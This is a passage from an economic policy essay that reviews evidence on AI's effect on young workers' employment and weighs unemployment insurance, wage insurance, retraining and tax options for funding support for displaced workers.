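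The serious problem with attributing the gap to AI is that adjusting for education halves it. Graduates' jobs may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling. But AI may also be good at exactly what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of its real effect. The data can barely separate these explanations, because graduates make up no more than 35 percent of any occupation in the least exposed group. However, young workers in exposed jobs that seldom require a degree have also fared worse, which suggests the problem isn't limited to graduates.

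Timing is another weak point. One study reviewed in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* finds that job postings for exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept part of this criticism in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. Once they allow for changes in each firm's total employment, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, and they attribute the earlier decline at least partly to other causes. By August they had also found that these within-firm estimates were more sensitive than the raw trends to how the data were handled.

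The ADP figures also may not apply fully to the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the margin of error on the survey figure includes zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, but differ on education, health and public administration. A decline in entry-level hiring for private office work therefore looks real, whatever its cause, but 19 percent is not a national estimate.

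Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, a monthly tracker last updated on 21 October 2026, shows the decline deepening, with faint signs of a similar pattern among workers up to age 34. But the gap between the most and least exposed jobs has not been widening faster. Since 2022, employment in the most exposed group has grown more slowly than in the least exposed by 5.8 percentage points a year for young women and 5.2 for young men. Over the past year, the difference was 1.8 points for young women and 4.2 for young men. Young women have recently been losing ground in the least exposed jobs too, which AI exposure cannot explain.

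### Why Danish firms that use AI look like those that don't

Humlum and Vestergaard linked survey answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to Danish records of pay and hours. This let them check whether the firms cutting back are the ones using AI, which comparing occupations cannot show. The survey covered eleven occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, customer support staff and software developers.

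Humlum and Vestergaard found no change in Danish chatbot users' pay or hours relative to non-users by December 2024, and could rule out average effects above 2 percent. Users earned more than non-users, but had already done so before ChatGPT existed. Early-career employment fell in several of the Danish occupations, as in the United States, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. The early-career share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points overall, and chatbot adoption would account for 0.14 points of that on the least favourable reading of their estimates.

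This is strong evidence that handing out chatbots did not lead Danish employers to shed staff, but weaker evidence about AI and entry-level jobs in general. The records stop in December 2024, within a year of when the American decline becomes significant in the stricter analysis. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is also very different from automating their work. If firms held off hiring because they expected AI to improve, those without chatbots would have done the same, and comparing them with firms that had chatbots would not reveal the effect. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge this possibility, though they consider large spillovers unlikely.

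Some evidence suggests a faster response elsewhere. Fortune (2025) reports that Goldman Sachs economist Ronnie Walker found no link between AI exposure and job outcomes across the US economy, although companies that had discussed AI in connection with their workforce had cut job openings more sharply. In the studies reviewed in *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), demand for replaceable skills such as writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 percent in online freelance markets, where clients can stop buying at any time. Ordinary employers adjust more slowly, so similar declines may reach their employees later.

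### Calm totals

ADP payroll data show no widespread job displacement up to June 2026. According to Fortune's account of Walker's analysis, companies cited AI as the cause of only a minority of the layoffs they discussed in their third-quarter 2025 results, although that share had risen notably over the year.

Such figures depend on what companies choose to announce. Executives may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and companies don't announce the hires they decided not to make. Technology layoffs are an especially poor measure of AI's effect. International Business Times' *Goldman Sachs Layoff Warning* gives a total of just over 52,000 for the first quarter of 2026, about half the 102,391 for 2023, when AI could do far less.

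Total employment can also hide opposite trends within an occupation. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker, employment of customer service representatives has fallen noticeably among workers aged 22 to 30 since ChatGPT came out, but has grown in every older group. Among home health aides, whose work has little exposure to AI, employment has grown most for the youngest workers.

Stable totals also don't rule out a real effect on young workers as a whole, because the group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs in the dashboard's sample in November 2022, and about 57 percent of young workers in the *Canaries* study were in the two most exposed groups. A 21-point shortfall among those highly exposed young workers is about 0.9 percent of all jobs, spread over three and a half years. Even if AI caused all of it and nobody affected found other work, the national unemployment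 rate would have risen by less than a percentage point.

The totals are also a poor guide to where job losses are heading. If AI removes 0.2 percent of jobs every year, it will have removed 0.6 percent after three years. If it instead removes 0.1 percent in the first year and the annual loss doubles each year after that, the three-year total is 0.7 percent. No national survey could detect the difference, but in the second case AI removes 3.2 percent of jobs in the sixth year alone. The three scenarios for 2030 are similarly hard to distinguish before 2027.

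The unemployment rate can also hold steady while it becomes harder for displaced workers to find new jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that both hiring and separations have fallen since 2022 across age groups and levels of exposure. If the separation rate and the job-finding rate both fall by a quarter, unemployment stays at 3.8 percent, as in the earlier example, but the average job search lengthens from a little over four months to almost six. Workers whom AI displaces after that will face the slower job market.

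## What is known about policies and how to pay for them

The best evidence on helping displaced workers comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, which the US government created in 1974 for people who lost their jobs to imports or offshoring. It paid for retraining and extended unemployment benefits while people trained. Older workers who took a lower-paid job could instead choose wage insurance, which temporarily covered part of the lost pay. A termination clause took effect on 1 July 2022. The Labor Department has certified no new groups of workers since then, so only people certified earlier still receive benefits.

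### Retraining and wage insurance

Retraining is hard to evaluate because people who sign up for it differ from those who don't. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, got around this by using the way the Labor Department assigned applications to investigators. Some investigators approved more applications than others, so similar groups of laid-off workers could get different decisions. Hyman followed about 300,000 workers through 20 years of earnings records.

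Retrained workers gave up roughly $10,000 in pay while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who had not retrained. A third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more, but by the tenth year the two groups' annual incomes were the same. Hyman thinks the new skills went out of date. Most of the courses were short and vocational, and the gains faded only in states where training was short.

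Training cost about $10,000 a year and extended benefits another $15,000, so two years of both cost about $50,000 per person, roughly the same as the gain in earnings. Hyman estimates an annual rate of return between 0 and 9.1 percent and considers this a lower bound, partly because not everyone who qualified enrolled. On these numbers, retraining is a reasonable investment with a modest return.

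The programme's wage insurance was open to workers aged 50 or over and required no training. It paid up to half the difference between a worker's old and new pay for up to two years, so someone whose pay fell from $40,000 to $32,000 could receive up to $4,000 a year. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, 2024) used records on 76,500 workers to compare people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, so they subtracted the difference in outcomes between the same two age groups among workers whose applications the Labor Department had turned down.

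Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. Over four years, they earned over $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments, than workers just too young to qualify, who earned an average of $68,630. Most of this gain came from returning to work sooner, and they did not end up in worse-paid jobs. The employment advantage had disappeared after four years.

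The government also saved money, because extra tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits exceeded the payments. But the slightly younger workers used for comparison were in an expensive programme with compulsory training and long-lasting benefits, so the saving would probably be smaller compared with ordinary unemployment insurance.

Minor eligibility rules can also undermine a scheme of this kind. A Canadian trial covered 75 percent of lost pay but gave people only 26 weeks to find a full-time job, which many could not do. A German scheme required workers to apply before they started their new job. Few people used either scheme, and the measured effects were modest or too uncertain to interpret.

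*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia workers, suggests that wage insurance and retraining have similar long-run effects on earnings and employment. If so, wage insurance is better value, since it doesn't involve paying for a course. But in counties with high unemployment, retraining made workers about 28 percentage points more likely to change industry and 20 points more likely to move to another local labour market, while wage insurance had no effect on either. If AI shrinks a whole group of occupations, getting people to change industry or move elsewhere may matter more than getting them back to work a few months earlier.

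These studies provide no evidence on the research agenda's other two instruments, regulatory sandboxes and grants for organisational innovation, which act on firms. A fair test would resemble Hyman's. It would compare firms that narrowly won a grant or sandbox place with firms that narrowly missed out, and it would need to track what happened to workers as well as the firms' productivity.

### When everyone is looking at once

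Suppose 100 laid-off office workers compete for 60 suitable openings. If ten of them have wage insurance, those ten will search harder and accept lower offers, so most of them will probably get jobs. A study comparing them with the other 90 would show a large benefit. If all 100 have wage insurance, still only 60 will find work, unless employers create more openings because workers will accept less. Without those extra openings, the government pays subsidies to many of the 60 and saves little on benefits.

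Hyman and colleagues warn that their favourable cost estimate assumes a programme too small to affect the wider labour market. They found similar effects in places with high and low unemployment. This is encouraging, but it only shows that wage insurance helps a few people in a weak labour market, not that it would help everyone there at once.

Ioana Marinescu, a labour economist at the University of Pennsylvania, cites similar findings for job-search assistance in an interview on the Empiricrafting podcast, *Ioana Marinescu on Insuring Workers*. Helping unemployed people apply for more jobs stops working when a programme helps many people in one labour market, because they compete with each other for the same jobs.

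Retraining has the same weakness, and it also takes time. An evaluation for the Labor Department that Hyman discusses found that the trade programme did little for its participants. The evaluation followed people who had lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006, many of whom finished their courses during the financial crisis. Office workers who retrain during a fast transition could also finish in a weak job market, and AI might affect their new occupation before they enter it.

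Crowding is less of a problem for ordinary unemployment benefits. Marinescu argues that when applicants far outnumber vacancies, employers fill almost as many jobs even if generous benefits make some people search less, as economists usually worry. Her research on the pandemic supports this. So a sudden wave of displacement weakens the case for the two programmes with the best trial results and strengthens the case for simply paying people.

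### Who unemployment insurance covers and who pays for it

In the United States, each state runs its own unemployment insurance. Employers pay a tax on wages into a state trust fund held at the federal Treasury, and the state pays benefits from it. States are supposed to save in good years, and a state that runs out can borrow from the federal government.

Many states have not saved enough for unemployment benefits. The usual standard is a reserve that would cover a year of benefits in an average recession. At the start of 2026, 18 states met it, down from 31 before the pandemic, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *State Unemployment Insurance Trust Fund Solvency Report 2026* (2026). Two states owed the federal government a total of $21.4 billion, and California owed nearly all of it.

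When a state doesn't repay a federal loan for unemployment benefits on time, its employers pay a higher federal unemployment tax, and the rate rises each year until the debt is gone. In California the rate reached 1.8 percent for 2025, three times the standard rate. The tax applies only to the first $7,000 of a worker's annual pay, so this comes to at most $126 per worker. But the design is perverse, because it raises the cost of employing people in the states that have had the most trouble paying for unemployment benefits.

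State taxes also apply to each worker's pay only up to a ceiling, and in some states the ceiling doesn't rise with wages. The Niskanen Center's *Back to the Base-ics* recommends setting the ceiling at a fixed share of the state's average wage, so that revenue keeps up with benefits. When the ceiling is low, revenue depends more on how many people have jobs than on what they earn. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, about 8 percent fewer people have jobs than would without AI.

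Coverage is poor even now. For fiscal year 2026, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Outlook* assumes an unemployment rate of 4.0 percent, but the rate for people drawing benefits is only 1.3 percent. Several groups miss out:

- Most unemployed people may never apply, according to Economic Security Project's *Shaping Markets*.
- Many freelancers and gig workers neither pay in nor qualify, as AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* points out.
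- About 2 million people a year use up their benefits, against 5.8 million who start receiving them.
- People looking for a first job have no earnings record to claim on.

Omitting the last group is a problem because, if AI caused the fall in young workers' employment in exposed occupations, the people AI has hurt most so far are those employers never hired.

The extreme scenario would exhaust the state unemployment funds. For 2030, the U.S. Department of Labor projects $45 billion in benefits, $51 billion in state tax revenue and net reserves of $118 billion, assuming unemployment of 3.7 percent. If unemployment were 11.9 percent instead and benefits rose in proportion, they would cost about $145 billion a year. Even if tax revenue held up, the gap would be about $94 billion a year, and the reserves would last 15 months. Actual spending might be lower, but mainly because people would use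 up their benefits before finding a new job.

Congress can expand unemployment benefits, as it did during the pandemic. Total unemployment benefits came to about $850 billion in fiscal years 2020 and 2021, and regular state benefits made up less than a quarter of that. The emergency programmes could be temporary because most employers were waiting to reopen, whereas workers displaced by AI would have less reason to expect their old jobs back.

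### A wage tax when wages stand still

Unemployment insurance is a small part of the fiscal problem. About three quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labour (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026, *The future of tax policy*). In the extreme scenario, total pay is almost the same as it would be without AI.

If GDP without AI is 100 and workers earn 60 of it, a 15 percent tax on pay raises 9, or 9 percent of GDP. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 132 but pay is still about 60, so the same tax raises about 9, or 6.8 percent of GDP. Keeping revenue at 9 percent of GDP would require a tax rate of about 20 percent.

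The government has no less money than before, but it has more to pay for. Three times as many people are unemployed, and the builders and care aides it employs or pays for cost a third more. Fully compensating cognitive workers would take another 9 percent of GDP. The new income goes mostly to owners of capital:

| Tax base (GDP without AI = 100) | Without AI | Extreme scenario | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
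| Wages | 60 | 60 | almost none |
| Household consumption | 56 | 62 | +11% |
| Capital income | 40 | 73 | +81% |

The consumption figures use Chen's illustrative assumption that workers spend 80 percent of their income and owners of capital 20 percent.

### Which taxes could replace it

Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing consumption before capital income. They explain why in a technical companion paper, Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*. A tax on capital income reduces the return on saving, while a steady tax on consumption doesn't. Suppose someone has $100 and can earn 5 percent on it. With a 25 percent sales tax, the money buys $80 worth of goods today or $84 worth next year, so waiting still pays 5 percent. A 25 percent tax on the return cuts that to 3.75 percent. People then invest less, which in the scenario model holds wages down.

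The United States has no European-style national consumption tax, so it would first have to create one. Korinek and Lockwood would have the tax cover AI services that consumers buy, such as chatbot subscriptions, robot delivery, or generated text and images. Businesses would not pay it on AI they use to produce something else. Otherwise a law firm would pay tax on its AI system and add the cost to its fees, and its clients would pay tax on the tax.

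They would also tax economic rents, which are returns above the minimum that makes an investment worthwhile. Land, radio spectrum, unique datasets and monopoly profits can all produce rents, and taxing them doesn't discourage investment. But rents are hard to tell apart from luck. A company that earns ten times its investment may have a monopoly, or it may be the one success among ten risky bets, in which case taxing it heavily would discourage people from making similar bets. Ordinary returns to capital would be taxed last at this stage, and only if consumption taxes prove too hard to collect.

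The order changes in a second, more speculative stage, when AI systems run companies on their own and reinvest nearly everything. Little of their output would reach human consumers or show up as taxable profit. Korinek and Lockwood treat taxation at that point as a harvesting problem, like deciding how much timber to cut from a growing forest. In their simplest model, the best annual tax on these systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent.

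Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxes on robots and computing power before that stage, comparing them to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution. Korinek was an unpaid adviser to Anthropic when he wrote this and now works there. Anthropic would presumably welcome the advice, although the company had no input and the reasoning is mostly standard public finance. Not all specialists accept that reasoning. Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez, whom the technical paper cites, recommend taxing capital income, including ordinary returns. Korinek and Lockwood also consider only how to raise revenue, so they don't address economists' arguments for a temporary tax to slow automation.

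One weakness of the consumption tax is that much of its revenue could come too late. In the table, household consumption grows far less than capital income, because owners of capital save most of what they earn. Those savings aren't taxed until they are spent, perhaps decades later, but displaced workers need support within a few years. Funding the compensation for cognitive workers would take an extra consumption tax of about 19 percent, roughly Germany's standard rate of value-added tax, or an extra 16 percent on capital income. These figures ignore how people would change their behaviour. The two rates are close enough that the efficiency argument could still favour the consumption tax, but that tax also takes more from displaced workers themselves. Korinek and Lockwood answer that the government can offset this with transfers, or tax income minus savings at rates that rise with spending.

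One proposal is to prepare with instruments that pay out only if AI succeeds. A sovereign wealth fund could buy shares in AI companies on the public's behalf, and companies could sign windfall clauses, which are voluntary promises to share exceptional profits. If AI disappoints, the public gains little but has committed to no new tax. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, compares the possible changes to the arrival of the welfare state and the income tax, and notes that such innovations sometimes came late.

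### Insurance or a dividend

In *Resilient by Design*, Marinescu proposes two programmes because nobody knows how bad the job losses will be. The first, AI Adjustment Insurance, copies the trade programme. Workers who lose a job to AI would get longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. This suits a transition in which people have to change jobs but new jobs exist. The second, the Digital Dividend, is a small, unconditional cash payment to everyone that the government could increase if work became permanently scarce. A tax on the digital sector would pay for it. In the interview, Marinescu suggests a sales tax and explains that a broad tax is harder to avoid than one on AI alone. Marinescu sits on Anthropic's economic advisory board, though the tax would presumably apply to Anthropic's own sales.

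Marinescu wants both in place before the damage is visible, because legislation is slow and insurance should reassure people in advance. Funding rules matter too. Congress capped spending on the trade programme, so it reached only a small share of the workers hurt by trade.

A universal payment costs a lot for what each person gets. Giving every American $1,000 a year would take about $340 billion, eight times current spending on unemployment benefits. Divided among the roughly 20 million people out of work in the extreme scenario, the same money would provide about $17,000 each. The insurance is cheaper, but someone has to decide which workers lost their jobs because of AI. Marinescu suggests looking at whether the occupation is highly exposed to AI and whether the employer has recently bought AI software, and accepts that officials would make mistakes. Employers may also have their own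 reasons to blame AI for job losses or to avoid blaming it.

That difficulty is one reason to avoid special measures for AI. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* describes a hypothetical subsidy for radiologists, who turn out not to need it, and recommends preparing unemployment insurance for any shock instead. The *AI Disruption Plan* from the think tank Third Way also starts with unemployment insurance, calling for a national system with a guaranteed minimum benefit and wider eligibility. In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes that labour unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, which would also bring unemployed people into contact with unions.

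There is less agreement about how much to do. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* favours targeted measures that can change over time, arguing that AI will affect some workers far more than others. Monroe's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* (2026), written for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank, argues that sweeping displacement would need policies beyond unemployment insurance. The centre's longer plan, *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, argues that uncertainty is not a reason to wait. These positions are compatible if governments start with targeted help and agree in advance when to expand it. The unemployment rate alone would be a poor trigger, because it can stay flat while finding a new job gets much harder.

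Michael Solon, a fellow at the conservative Hudson Institute, and Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, reject the whole approach in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*. They argue that large safety nets have failed before and could leave millions of people idle. This is a fair worry about benefits that stop when someone takes a job, but it hardly applies to wage insurance, which people receive only if they work. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to Presidents Clinton and Obama, objects to universal payments for a different reason. In *On AI* (2026), he argues that Silicon Valley promoted basic income as a way to live with mass joblessness, and that the goal should be full employment.

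In October 2026, Robert Litan, who has been proposing wage insurance since the 1980s, published a costed plan titled *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. As the title suggests, he thinks the government can afford such insurance.

Wage insurance pays people according to how much pay they have lost, so the government could offer it without working out whether AI, imports or bad management had ended a job. Some older proposals would have opened it to a much broader group of workers. Covering losses from any cause would cost more than a programme for AI alone, and it would still not help people who cannot find any job, including graduates looking for their first.
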